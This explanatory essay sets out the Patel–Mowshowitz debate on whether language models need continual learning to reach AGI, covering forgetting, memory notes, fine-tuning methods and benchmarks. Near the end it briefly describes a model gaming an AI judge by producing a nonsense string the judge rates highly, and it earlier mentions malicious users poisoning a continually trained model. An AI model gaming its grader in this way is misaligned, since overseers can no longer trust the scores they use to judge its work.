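# Zvi Mowshowitz's reply to Dwarkesh Patel on continual learning and AGI timelines

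## What did Patel argue, and what do language models lack?

Continual learning is the ability to keep improving from experience after initial training, without losing what was already learned. People do this all their lives, but large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly do not. A model that has done a customer's work for six months is no better at it than on the first day. AI forecasters disagree about how much this matters. Their views on it affect when they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that could do nearly all the knowledge work people do, and what they think existing models can do to office jobs in the meantime.

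Dwarkesh Patel and Zvi Mowshowitz set out different answers in June 2025. Patel hosts a podcast of long interviews about AI, science and history, and often debates timelines with his guests, meaning their forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Mowshowitz, a former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, writes about new developments in AI on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase.

Patel published his essay on the website of the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) on 2 June. He first called it "Why I have slightly longer timelines than some of my guests", the title cited in a blog post of 5 June, *Dwarkesh's problems with LLMs* (2025). His list of essays now calls it *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. The first title fits better, since Patel is gloomy about the next few years and close to euphoric about the ones after. Mowshowitz's reply, *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*,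 followed within about ten days, since his roundup *AI #120* lists it among that week's posts, alongside news of a Gemini model that Google had numbered 0605, for 5 June. In the last part of the reply, Mowshowitz discusses a related paper that he found unpersuasive, *The Era of Experience*, in which David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that AI systems will have to learn continuously from their environments.

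### Training, then freezing

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it outputs for a given input. The weights start out random. During training, the model predicts a piece of text, and a program measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The first and largest stage, pretraining, does this over a vast body of text. Later stages use examples of good answers and reinforcement learning (RL), which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The developer then freezes the weights and releases the model. After that, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out, telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change its weights.

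A frozen model can still adapt within a session. Its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, holds the conversation so far. If that text includes three examples of a format, the model will usually follow the format in the fourth. This is called in-context learning. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the next session starts with the same weights and an empty window. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this condition to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories. The model has an enormous store of old knowledge and a large short-term memory, but it can't add what is in its short-term memory to that store.

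Some chat products seem to remember their users because they keep notes in a separate database and consult them when needed. Transformer compares this to the film *Memento*, whose hero tattoos clues on himself because he cannot form memories. Notes work well for facts, such as a user's job or the spelling a magazine prefers. Much of the disagreement between Patel and Mowshowitz is about whether notes can also convey a skill.

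The obvious remedy is to keep training the model on whatever it meets at work. The trouble is that the same weights serve every task, so an update that helps with one can damage another. Let L_old be the model's error on things it already does and L_new its error on the new material. A training step on the new material moves the weights by −η∇L_new, where ∇L_new is the gradient (the direction in which the new error rises fastest) and η is a small step size. To a first approximation the old error then changes by

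ΔL_old ≈ −η (∇L_old · ∇L_new)

If the two gradients point roughly the same way, the old skill improves along with the new one. If they are at right angles, the old skill stays as it was. If they point in opposing directions, the error on the old skill grows, and nothing in the procedure corrects it because the old material is no longer in the training data. Over many such steps, the model can lose an old ability. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. Mixing old examples in with the new ones helps because it puts L_old back into the sum. One theory is that the human brain does something similar, with the hippocampus storing an experience quickly and the cortex then absorbing it slowly, mixed in with others.

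According to Transformer, forgetting is as inevitable in large language models as in toy ones, and there is some evidence that larger models forget more. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay by a researcher in the field, presents forgetting as less severe. Wider networks forget less on visual tasks, partly because their gradients for different tasks are closer to perpendicular. Pretrained models forget less than models trained from scratch. A network that seems to have forgotten a task also often retains traces of it, and retraining the output layers can recover the task.

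The essay's best evidence that new training need not erase earlier learning is the ordinary training pipeline. Developers put a model through pretraining, then fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on additional data), then RL, using very different data at each stage. If each stage wiped out the one before, the products would not work. That seems right, and it rules out the idea that any update requires retraining on everything from the beginning. But specialists run those stages, a few at a time, with carefully chosen mixtures of data. The pipeline is much weaker evidence that a model could learn from thousands of small updates based on one office's feedback, which is what Patel wants.

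Even if forgetting were solved, products would still lack some of what Patel wants, because developers have other reasons to keep weights frozen. If a model updated on every user's feedback, malicious users could easily train it to be racist. The abstract of a conference keynote, *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), also warns that many existing alignment techniques assume a single static base model.

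### The argument in steps

Patel writes informally, but the core of the essay comes apart into four premises and a conclusion.

1. People are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. Raw intelligence matters less.
2. Language models do not improve this way. A user is stuck with the abilities the model ships with.
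3. The tools for teaching a model after release, chiefly better prompts and RL fine-tuning, do not fill the gap.
4. Nobody has an obvious way to build continuous online learning into models of the present kind.
5. So models will not be able to work as actual employees within the next few years, even if they do many separate tasks tolerably well.

Patel supports the first premise with the example of his own video editors, who became very good by noticing what the audience responds to and what excites him. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered in a comment under the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that most people would count fast learning on the job as a part of intelligence. That objection is mostly about labels, and his other one is stronger. He thinks something else stops the models first on most useful tasks. In autonomous software engineering, they could not at the time match a person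 who had three hours, which he attributes to their being bad agents or simply confused. A new employee can learn little about a workplace in three hours, so an inability to learn on the job probably doesn't explain that gap. Even if Patel is right about what makes people valuable, he may be wrong about what limits the models in many jobs. Greenblatt allows that learning may well be the limit for the podcast work.

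Patel (2025) returned to the second premise six months later in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He observes that before releasing a model, AI companies are paying to train it in skills such as navigating a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argues that this approach would be doomed if a human-like learner were close.

The third premise needs the most support, because Patel has to show that each substitute for learning falls short. He says written instructions fail just as nobody learns the saxophone from another student's notes. RL fine-tuning needs somebody to build a practice environment for each subtask, which his editors never needed. He can imagine a smarter model that takes high-level feedback, invents its own practice problems and trains on them, but he thinks this would be really hard and doubts that it would generalise across different kinds of work. Another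 substitute is compaction, which replaces a long session with a summary so that work can continue. Patel expects it to be brittle outside software, and he has seen it fail in software too. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would undo an optimisation it had worked out with him, because the summary left out the reason for it.

The fourth premise rests on Patel not seeing a solution, and he says himself that he is no AI researcher. He also limits the claim by giving even odds to human-like learning in white-collar work by 2032. But Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with him on the podcast some months later. Herbie Bradley, in a reaction reprinted in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, also wrote that most researchers he knows consider continual learning a big problem to solve before AGI.

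Patel's conclusion is narrower than the essay's later title suggests. He expects many tasks to be automated, and even if AI progress stopped entirely, he would still expect some white-collar jobs to disappear, though less than a quarter of them. But he denies that a firm could use a model in place of an employee and have it get better at the job with experience.

### A hundred hours of podcast tools

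Most of Patel's evidence comes from his own business. He estimates he has spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for the podcast. The tools rewrite automatic transcripts to make them readable, pick out clips to post on Twitter, and draft essays with him passage by passage. These are short, self-contained tasks with text as input and output, so they should suit a language model as well as any task does. He rates the results 5/10. Although Claude 4 Opus could technically handle the transcripts, he still pays a person to do them because the person learns what he likes.

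Patel's most revealing example is writing essays with a model. He gives it an outline and asks for one passage at a time. Its suggestions for about the first four paragraphs are all bad. He then rewrites a paragraph from scratch, shows the model his version and tells it bluntly how poor its own was, and its suggestions become good. By the end of the session, the model has lost what it learned about his style, so he has to start over with the next essay.

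A new hire might also earn 5/10 in the first week, so the score alone is not evidence about learning. Patel's case depends on the score not improving, and the only record of that is his own impression. He was one user grading by his own taste, with the models of mid-2025, and he did not compare different set-ups. His experience is still some evidence, because he was motivated, knew the field well, and came away with longer timelines after a hundred hours of work. That counts against the view that stuffy management is all that keeps large companies from using these tools.

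Patel's experience doesn't show that no set-up would have worked, and the essay-writing case suggests that one would. If a rewritten paragraph is enough to correct the model, then the model needs little information and can use it, and lacks only a way to carry that information into later sessions. Mowshowitz calls this "totally, totally a Skill Issue", gamers' slang for a fault in the player rather than the game. He suggests collecting good examples of such exchanges and loading them at the start of every session. Greenblatt thinks simple fine-tuning with a bit of RL would solve these exact tasks, and that nobody had yet packaged it as an easy feature. Neither reports testing his suggestion on Patel's transcripts, so both remain plausible guesses.

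In Patel's favor, prose style is probably the easiest part of an editor's knowledge to put into examples, since it is all on the page. It is harder to write down what an editor knows after six months about which moments an audience will share, and the co-writing sessions do not test that knowledge. Patel has good evidence about what a determined user could get out of the products of June 2025, but little evidence about what the technology allows.

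### Copies that pool what they learn

The belief that makes Patel cautious about the next few years also makes him very bullish about the next few decades. When an employee learns something, she has to teach it to her colleagues before they can use it. A company can run many copies of one model, and Patel expects that copies which learn at work could combine their lessons. One AI would then in effect be learning every job in the world at once. He thinks such a system might quickly become a superintelligence, even with no further algorithmic progress. He calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" and distinguishes it from the more familiar scenario in which AI systems speed up progress by designing smarter successors.

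Patel assumes that the copies could combine their lessons, but catastrophic forgetting makes that assumption less safe. An update that suits an accountant's copy may conflict with one that suits a video editor's, and somebody would have to merge the two without losing what either copy learned. Greenblatt estimates that a human lifetime takes about 3 × 10²³ operations, and he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, some three thousand times as many. If a machine could learn as much from each example as the best people do, with the same amount of computation as a brain, existing hardware would already be enough for vastly superhuman AI. He infers that AI will either learn less from each example or need much more computation to learn as much, and in the second case the explosion might be slower than Patel imagines.

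Patel does not expect continual learning to come as a surprise. Companies have every incentive to release an innovation early, so he thinks the public will see a broken early version well before one that learns as a person does.

### What Mowshowitz grants

Mowshowitz accepts more of Patel's argument than his tone suggests. He writes that continual learning is "not solved… yet", and he has run into the compaction problem himself and finds it very annoying. He concedes that RL and other fine-tuning have limits even in industrial quantities. He also concedes that memory features and cheap add-on training do not bring radical changes, though he thinks they could handle the sort of preferences Patel wants a model to pick up. He strongly agrees with Patel that nobody who has used these models at their best could think AI is not on track for AGI.

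Patel and Mowshowitz both think that language models lack continual learning and that AGI is coming. They disagree about whether AI needs continual learning to transform the economy, or whether firms can rearrange work around what models already do. They also disagree about how to supply it. Patel wants something close to the way a person learns, while Mowshowitz would accept a set of tools that gets the same work done by other means. Patel expects the wait to last years, and Mowshowitz expects it to be shorter.

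## Can AI transform work without learning on the job?

In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) estimates that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have gone away. He was answering Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, who had argued on Patel's podcast that even if progress stalled completely, companies could collect data on office tasks so easily that AI would be doing those tasks within five years. Patel doubts that more data would change much without continual learning.

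Mowshowitz disagrees. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he argues that models stuck at roughly their mid-2025 level, with no continual learning, would still have a transformational impact. People would find many more uses for them and gradually rebuild work around what they can do, rather than give up on a model because it didn't fit a job meant for a human.

Patel and Mowshowitz are partly arguing about different claims. In his essay, Patel denies that frozen models would be far more transformative than the internet, which is a high bar. His summary on Twitter leaves out that comparison, and Mowshowitz replies to the summary. Mowshowitz never mentions the 25% figure, and he admits that nobody agrees on what "transformational" means. Patel's figure is also imprecise, because it covers everything from nearly a quarter of office jobs to hardly any, and unlike Bricken he sets no deadline.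 If frozen models eliminated one office job in five, Patel's forecast would be correct, but most people would still call the result a transformation.

One reader of Mowshowitz's post disagreed, putting frozen models at 7 to 7.5, or at most 8, on the Technological Richter Scale, which *AI and the Technological Richter Scale* takes from Nate Silver's book *On the Edge*. Like the earthquake scale, it is logarithmic, so each step up represents a much larger effect. The reader agreed that a 7.5 is a very big deal by ordinary standards, but was comparing it with the Singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence. By that standard, Mowshowitz is wrong even if the models could do everything he says.

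In February 2026, Mowshowitz made a more precise forecast while commenting on Patel's interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He would expect AI to take over most of the tasks in white-collar digital jobs, given ten years of adaptation to the models of that time. He specified tasks rather than full jobs, and Patel had already granted that AI would automate many tasks.

But AI can eliminate jobs by automating only some of their tasks. Suppose it takes over half the work of ten insurance clerks. Their firm could keep all ten and process more claims, or it could give the remaining work to five of them and dismiss the others. In the second case, half the jobs are gone even though AI cannot do any clerk's whole job. So Patel can be right that models make poor employees and still be wrong about the 25% figure. That figure also depends on firms being bad at dividing up jobs, or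 on demand growing enough to keep people busy.

Patel has continued to focus on whole jobs. In August 2026, he wrote in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that AIs could not do whole jobs as competently as people if they carried only written notes from one session to the next. Mowshowitz suspects that Patel is generalizing wrongly from his own work. He calls Patel a 99th-percentile performer and thinks that most hours of office work are far more routine than Patel's. Neither offers data on how routine most office work is.

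### What an employee costs to train

Mowshowitz also argues that few people have tried very hard to make AI useful in a particular role, while employers put enormous effort into making people useful. In many jobs, a new hire loses the employer money for years. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and, by his count, four years of residency. Residency requires subsidies because it does not pay for itself. Even after training, an employer is stuck with many of an employee's limitations, much as Patel complains of being stuck with a model's.

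The equivalent investment in AI would be a specialised model with a huge computing budget and its own tools. The model would not have to handle every case, because a second program could spot unfamiliar ones and send them to a supervisor, as firms tell junior staff to do.

Mowshowitz cites an estimate that people spend one hour learning for every two hours working, and that a little less than half of that learning happens on the job. The estimate comes from Claude Opus, and Mowshowitz says only that he finds it reasonable. A rough check suggests that the figure for learning away from the job is in the right range. Forty years at 2,000 hours a year is 80,000 hours of work, which implies 40,000 hours of learning, a little over half of it away from the job. Thirteen years of school at about 1,000 hours a year, plus a college degree, would account for most of the learning away from the job. The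 on-the-job figure, which is the one in dispute, is much harder to check because people learn while they work and nobody records the two separately.

Taken at face value, the ratio also helps Patel, since a frozen model would miss nearly 20,000 hours of learning at work. Employers also pay for little of the schooling, which comes with the new hire much as pretraining comes with the model. A fairer comparison is between what an employer spends on someone after hiring them and what it spends on setting up a model. Patel spent a hundred hours on his podcast tools, or two and a half working weeks, while he gives a video editor about six months to learn the job. That supports Mowshowitz's argument, although the editor does much of the learning unprompted, while Patel put in all the hours on the tools himself.

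In February 2026 Mowshowitz offered to bet that Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, could do most of a video editor's tasks if it got as much human attention over six months as a new editor gets. It would need copious notes and continual supervision. He jokes that the employer would be using a newer model by the end of the six months. He does not report that anyone has tried this.

The joke helps explain why firms invest so little in fitting models to particular roles. That work loses much of its value if a better model arrives in six months, so waiting is often sensible. If progress stalled, the same work would stay useful for years, and a firm could copy the result as often as it liked. How little firms do today is therefore weak evidence about what they would do if models stopped improving. I think this is the strongest part of Mowshowitz's case, and it does not depend on Claude's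 estimate.

### One skill at a time

Patel made a stronger case in December 2025, starting from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been deciding whether dots on slides were macrophages, a kind of immune cell, or just looked like them. The AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel thinks this misses why people are worth hiring. Each laboratory prepares slides differently, and building a custom training pipeline for one laboratory's slides, then another for its next small task, would cost more than it saved. A person can learn both tasks from a little feedback. He argues that workers make a hundred such judgments a day, which differ by person and by day, so no fixed set of skills can automate even a single job.

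This is a problem for Mowshowitz's plan to invest heavily and copy the result. If a pipeline costs F to build and saves s at each of n workplaces, it pays only when

n × s > F

For tax returns n may be in the millions, but for one laboratory's slides it is 1. The answer therefore depends largely on how much of a typical job consists of tasks that many workplaces share, and neither man cites a measurement of this share. Cheaper training would strengthen Mowshowitz's case, because a lower F makes smaller tasks worth automating.

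Patel also argues that AI companies' spending on teaching models to use browsers and Excel is pointless if models will soon learn such things on the job, and that AGI is not near if they won't. He quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares the practice to the expert systems of earlier decades, when programmers tried to write specialists' reasoning directly into software. Patel makes a similar argument about robotics. He says the hardware is good enough, since people learn to operate existing robots by remote control with very little training, yet developers still have to collect data in a thousand homes to teach a robot to fold laundry.

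Patel anticipates two replies. The first is that this training will produce an automated AI researcher that then works out how to learn from experience. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. He adds that an AI researcher would not need to be trained to make PowerPoint slides. The second reply is that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks people underrate how many skills are specific to one company.

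The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because the spending only has to pay for itself before a better learner arrives. A company that expects one in two years can still profit from selling a model that is good at Excel this year. Amodei also rejects the premise. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he told Patel that the training is not meant to cover every skill. He compared it to early pretraining, when models trained on a narrow collection of text generalised poorly and models trained on a wide range of internet text did much better. He expects practice on many kinds of task to have the same effect. If he is right, training in separate skills could lead to general ability rather than being a sign that it is far off.

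In his February 2026 commentary, Mowshowitz answers more bluntly that companies train models this way because it clearly works, and learning on the fly does not yet. Even if it did, he asks, what would happen to the lessons when a new model replaced the old one every two months? His answer explains the spending without assuming anything about timelines, but the biologist's laboratory still needs a model that can interpret its particular slides.

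Amodei thinks that broad training, plus learning within a long context window, may be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and is certainly enough for trillions of dollars in revenue. He has an obvious commercial interest in saying so. His best evidence is programming, where he rarely hears customers complain that Claude lacks a year's experience at their company. Patel replies that a codebase serves as a written memory, which few other jobs have. Mowshowitz finds that reasonable, but thinks firms could fix this by writing more down. He agrees with Amodei that AI doesn't need continual learning "as such", and says there is already an easy way around the problem, but he replaces the method with the word "censored", so readers can't assess it.

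### Is slow adoption an excuse?

Patel thinks more firms haven't reorganised around AI models because the models still lack important abilities. He calls the common explanation, that new technology takes time to spread (diffusion), "cope", slang for a comforting excuse. He cites Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who points out that skilled, enterprising immigrants find a place in the economy at once. Patel argues that AI should be even easier to integrate, because it could read a company's messages and files in minutes and share skills between copies. Employers also struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones, but they could copy a model that had already performed well.

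The comparison counts against the view that AGI is already here and only lacks customers, but it is much less relevant to weaker systems. An immigrant can step into an existing job, while a firm may have to redesign the job before a current model is of much use, which takes time.

When Patel repeated the argument to Amodei, Amodei described how firms adopt Claude Code. Any developer can set it up easily, but large enterprises start using it many months after startups. They have to get through legal and security reviews, and managers have to justify the budget and plan a rollout to thousands of developers. This is good evidence that diffusion delays are real, since both kinds of firm get the same product. Patel then accepted "a slight slowdown" and said he was arguing against people who think we would basically have AGI if not for diffusion. Amodei said he didn't believe that either.

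Mowshowitz wrote that he had basically never disagreed with Patel so much, and that Patel had retreated to an entirely different claim. He thinks the main obstacle is persuading people to try the tools, and that most who do use only a small part of what the tools can do. He argues that anyone who expects businesses to keep finding new uses for existing models during a pause in frontier releases already believes that slow diffusion is holding AI back. His ten-year forecast describes what he expects to happen in such a pause.

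He does not think diffusion is the only obstacle, though. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, he wrote that outside coding, missing context and trouble with certain tasks, especially in computer use, were holding AI back more than a lack of intelligence. That is close to Patel's diagnosis, but Mowshowitz thinks people could fix much of it quickly if they put in the work.

### Productivity and revenue

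Patel is not sure that AI has made people more productive even in programming, where the models have advanced most. When he interviewed Amodei, he asked where the renaissance of new software was. He also cited a study of experienced developers working on code they already knew. They felt more productive with AI but, by his account, got about 20% less done. The result fits Patel's view, since the developers knew the code and the models did not. It would also fit Mowshowitz's view if the developers had not yet learned to use the tools well.

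Amodei replied that the gains inside Anthropic were unmistakable. He put the overall speed-up from coding models at 15–20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. Mowshowitz thinks that is too low and puts his own speed-up at more than 500%. But the developers in the study were wrong about their own productivity, so both men's impressions are weak evidence.

Revenue growth is more awkward for Patel. In December 2025 he wrote that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude too low for models as capable as knowledge workers, who earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. Two months later, Amodei told him that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. It reached $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025, and grew by another few billion in January 2026. Patel gave Amodei a figure of $50 trillion for all human wages, which is 5,000 times $10 billion.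 Another year of tenfold growth would cut that ratio to 500, though Amodei guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026. Patel had expected revenue in the hundreds of billions by 2030, along with significant progress on continual learning. At anything close to Anthropic's pace, revenue would reach that level well before 2030, with or without the progress on learning.

However, customers were paying for models that kept improving, and the original argument was about models frozen in June 2025. Patel also makes an exception for coding, so revenue from programming tools would not be evidence against his view. Both men expect patchy use while models keep changing and disagree about what would happen if the models stayed the same, so adoption and revenue figures cannot settle the matter. Testing this would require following a single model for several years to see whether firms kept getting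 more out of it, but most firms would switch to a newer one long before the test ended.

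## How could models be made to learn from experience?

### The saxophone lesson

Patel uses a saxophone lesson to argue that notes cannot replace learning. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, hearing the result and adjusting. Suppose instead that each student gets one attempt, which ends at her first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. Patel says that this method would never produce a saxophonist, and that it is the only way users can teach a language model.

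In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz questions Patel's confidence on this point. A model's notes can run to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), with billions more to look up when needed. They can include working programs and separate instructions for several copies of the model that share a job. The teacher can also send in exactly the same student, in the same mental state, as often as he likes. This helps a lot because with real students he can't tell whether the notes got better or the next child was more talented. With a frozen model, he can try two versions of the notes on the same task and keep the better one. But he needs a way to score each attempt, and for essays and video clips that takes Patel's own time.

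Mowshowitz adds that, with enough work and the right equipment, he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone essentially perfectly. But he would be doing most of the learning, by trial and error, and the robot would get the finished program. The example would be a better answer to Patel if the model wrote the program itself, because later sessions could then use the skill without relearning it. That could work for skills that someone can specify exactly and test automatically, such as hitting the right notes. It is much less promising for the kind of skill Patel has in mind, such as a video editor's sense of what an audience will enjoy.

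Patel restated the argument more strongly in August 2026. He argued that even an infinite line of students, each adding to the written notes, could not produce a text that let the next one play proficiently on her first try. At some point the experience has to go into the brain, and he expects the same of many workplace skills.

Patel's saxophone analogy is strong for skills a model lacks, since he is surely right that a child can't learn the instrument just by reading instructions. It is weak for facts and preferences that tell a model how to use skills it already has. A language model starting a job is often more like a professional musician joining a new band, who may need only a page about how the band likes to end its songs.

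### What frozen models learn from their own records

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that resembles Patel's line of students. The researchers designed 20 text games with hidden rules that a model could not know from its training. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Each model played each game five or ten times with frozen weights. The researchers then subtracted each model's average score in the first few attempts from its average in the last few.

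Claude Opus 5 got 5.1 points worse when nothing carried over between attempts. It improved by 11.4 points when it had the full record of earlier attempts in its context window, and by 27.1 points in Claude Code. The researchers also had 21 to 30 college students play each game, and the top scorers improved by 21.6 points on average.

So a later "student" can do much better because of what earlier ones recorded, at least when the lesson is a rule that fits into words. Notes can also be wrong. In a game about making gems, one set-up recorded a rule against many combinations after a single different one failed, and the rule excluded one that would have worked. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, learned more from raw records than from any method that summarised them as lessons, which supports Patel's distrust of summaries. But Opus 5 did slightly better with two of the summarising methods than with the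 raw records.

An office also changes from day to day, and some models handled change badly. When the characters or layout changed between attempts but the rules stayed the same, Claude Sonnet 5 improved less than half as fast, while Opus 5's rate of improvement fell by only about a seventh. Weaker systems sometimes remembered which menu position had worked and kept choosing it after the menu changed.

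*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer to office work. Professionals wrote 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments. Later assignments build on earlier ones and sometimes on a user's preferences. The best system, Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments when it had one chance to revise. But a submission fails if it misses anything on a checklist that averages 27 items, and a system that fails one assignment forfeits the rest of the series. Nobody ran the same system with its memory wiped between tasks, so the score is weak evidence of how much the memory helped.

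### Examples, memory files and comments

Mowshowitz's easiest remedy is to load curated examples of past work at the start of each session, so that the model would begin where Patel's co-writing sessions ended. The examples last as long as Patel keeps the file, and he can reuse them with new models.

A few examples may not be enough to satisfy a demanding reader. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had AI models and graduates of creative-writing programmes imitate 50 celebrated authors. The models, which included GPT-4o, were old by 2026 standards. When they worked from instructions and a few examples, expert readers preferred the human imitations by about six to one for style. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 of those authors. Expert readers then preferred the AI's version about 74% of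 the time for style and 58% for quality. The median cost was $81 per author.

This supports Greenblatt's guess that fine-tuning would solve Patel's podcast tasks, at least where they depend on style. It is less clear that examples in the context window would fail. According to a companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), fine-tuning took 583 times as many tokens as prompting, so the fine-tuned models had far more material as well as a different way of learning from it. Putting several hundred pages of Patel's prose in a modern context window might narrow the gap between prompting and fine-tuning.

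Memory files hold standing instructions, such as a note that a host dislikes rhetorical questions, which the software loads at the start of every session. Claude Code's is called CLAUDE.md, and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares such files to onboarding documents. They contain only what somebody has noticed and written down, so they miss the habits that a good editor has never had to describe. A mistaken rule also stays in force until someone deletes it, as the gem game shows.

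Claude Code tends to undo optimisations, and Mowshowitz suggests explaining the reason for them in a comment beside the code. Compaction shortens the conversation but doesn't change the file, so the model would see the reason again whenever it went to edit that passage. He did not yet know whether this worked, and his later experience gives some reason for doubt. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, he discusses a complaint by Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, that models kept trying to use a standard component where Karpathy had written his own. Mowshowitz had seen the same kind of mistake and thought that telling the models about the exception did not overcome their bias towards the usual approach. A model may therefore read the reason in a comment and still not act on it, and outside software there is often no obvious place to put such a comment.

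Mowshowitz bets that Claude Opus 4.6 could learn most of a video editor's tasks in six months, given notes like these and continual supervision. Patel had complained that models still did only a 7/10 job of picking the best clips from a transcript. Mowshowitz replied that this was a sign they would reach 9/10 reasonably soon, and guessed that Patel had not tried most of the available methods.

The bet does not quite test Patel's claim, because a supervisor who corrects every cut can get good videos from a model that never improves. A better test would compare the model's unsupervised drafts from the first and sixth months, keeping the same weights and changing only the notes. If the later drafts were no better, Patel would be right about learning even if Mowshowitz won the bet.

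### Changing the weights

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is the cheap add-on form of fine-tuning that Mowshowitz thinks could handle preferences like Patel's. Let W be one of the model's tables of weights, with d rows and k columns. LoRA leaves W alone and trains two thin tables, B with r columns and A with r rows, so that the model uses

W + BA

If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, less than 1% as many. Removing the add-on restores the original model. An add-on fits only the model it was trained with, so a firm has to make a new one whenever it upgrades the model.

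Somebody also has to run the training for each user. *WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a single network that turns a user's interactions into a personal LoRA. As new interactions arrive, the network updates a compact description of the user without rereading the whole history. The design is close to what Patel wants, but the researchers tested it on personalisation benchmarks and streams of past interactions, which still fall short of six months in a job.

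Mowshowitz also suggests fine-tuning the entire system from time to time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, describes a version of this in a comment under Patel's essay. Developers would train the model further on new data every week, and eventually every day, with more and more of the data coming from real work. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so the model can in principle retain more than it could with a small add-on, but it also risks forgetting more of what it had already learned.

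Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) measured that risk in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. They taught a small model, with 1.3 billion weights, 1,000 trivia facts one after another and then tested it on other general-knowledge questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with their own method, sparse memory finetuning. The model learned the new facts just as well with their method.

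Their method replaces one layer of the model with a table of a million memory slots, of which the model consults only a few for each token. When a new fact arrives, training changes only the 500 slots with the highest scores:

score of slot i = (share of lookups that go to slot i) × log[(N + 1) / (Nᵢ + 1)]

The lookups are those the model makes while processing the new fact. N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, and Nᵢ is the number of those that use slot i. If every batch uses a slot, the logarithm is zero and training doesn't change that slot. The new fact therefore goes into slots the model rarely needs for anything else. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) reports a similar result after adding memory layers to pretrained models. The models forgot very little, while full fine-tuning badly damaged performance on reasoning tasks such as school mathematics problems.

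These results weaken the case that forgetting makes weight updates impractical, but they are far from showing that a model can learn an employer's preferences. Each trivia fact has one right answer, and Lin and colleagues trained the model on dozens of rephrasings of it. An employer may show a preference once, for example by sighing at a draft, and somebody has to work out what the preference is before it can be rephrased for training.

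Mowshowitz's most ambitious remedy is a specialist model that passes unfamiliar cases to a supervisor. Forgetting is less of a problem for such a model because it needs to retain only what the job requires. The weak point is the program that spots unfamiliar cases. It may catch a strange invoice but miss a dull clip, which can look just like a good one. Unless someone also trains the model on the supervisor's answers or adds them to its notes, the answers won't improve it and the same questions will keep coming back.

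### A difference of degree

Greenblatt disputes Patel's view that RL is fundamentally unlike human learning. In his comment under the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he guesses that people mostly learn on the job by noticing, or hearing from a colleague, that something went well or badly, and then adjusting through something like an RL update in the brain. A model could learn the same way, but current models are worse at two parts of the process.

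Learning from experience depends partly on models checking their own work, and the check has to stay reliable while training pushes the model to score well on it. Otherwise, Karpathy says, a model trained against an AI judge can start producing a nonsense string such as "dhdhdhdh" because the judge gives it high marks. Learning also depends on sample efficiency, or how much a learner improves from each attempt. Greenblatt considers both to be differences of degree and says AI is improving at both. He also thinks better continual learning may well come from building on in-context learning instead.

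Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, tried something close to Greenblatt's idea. They use the user's next message as feedback. Suppose a user wanted only "yes" or "no" and complains about a longer answer. The model rereads its answer with the complaint in view, and the method compares two probabilities for each token:

A = log P(token | conversation and complaint) − log P(token | conversation)

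Training makes a token more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. Nobody has to grade the answer or build a practice environment. After Qwen3-8B, a small model, was trained on 14,000 real conversations, its score rose from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following instructions and from 62.5 to 63.3 on a test of knowledge. The gains are small, but the model got no worse on any of the tests.

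The researchers also had models adapt to individual simulated users with distinct preferences. This is probably the closest of these experiments to learning what an employer likes. Real employers are harder to learn from, since they may say nothing, change their minds, or react to a whole video without explaining which part they disliked.

Raw computing power is probably not the main obstacle. By Greenblatt's figures, a coming training run will use about as much computation as a human brain would in 3,300 lifetimes. If a lifetime is 75 years, that is enough for about 500,000 six-month apprenticeships at the brain's efficiency, or 500 if the method needed a thousand times as much computation as a brain.

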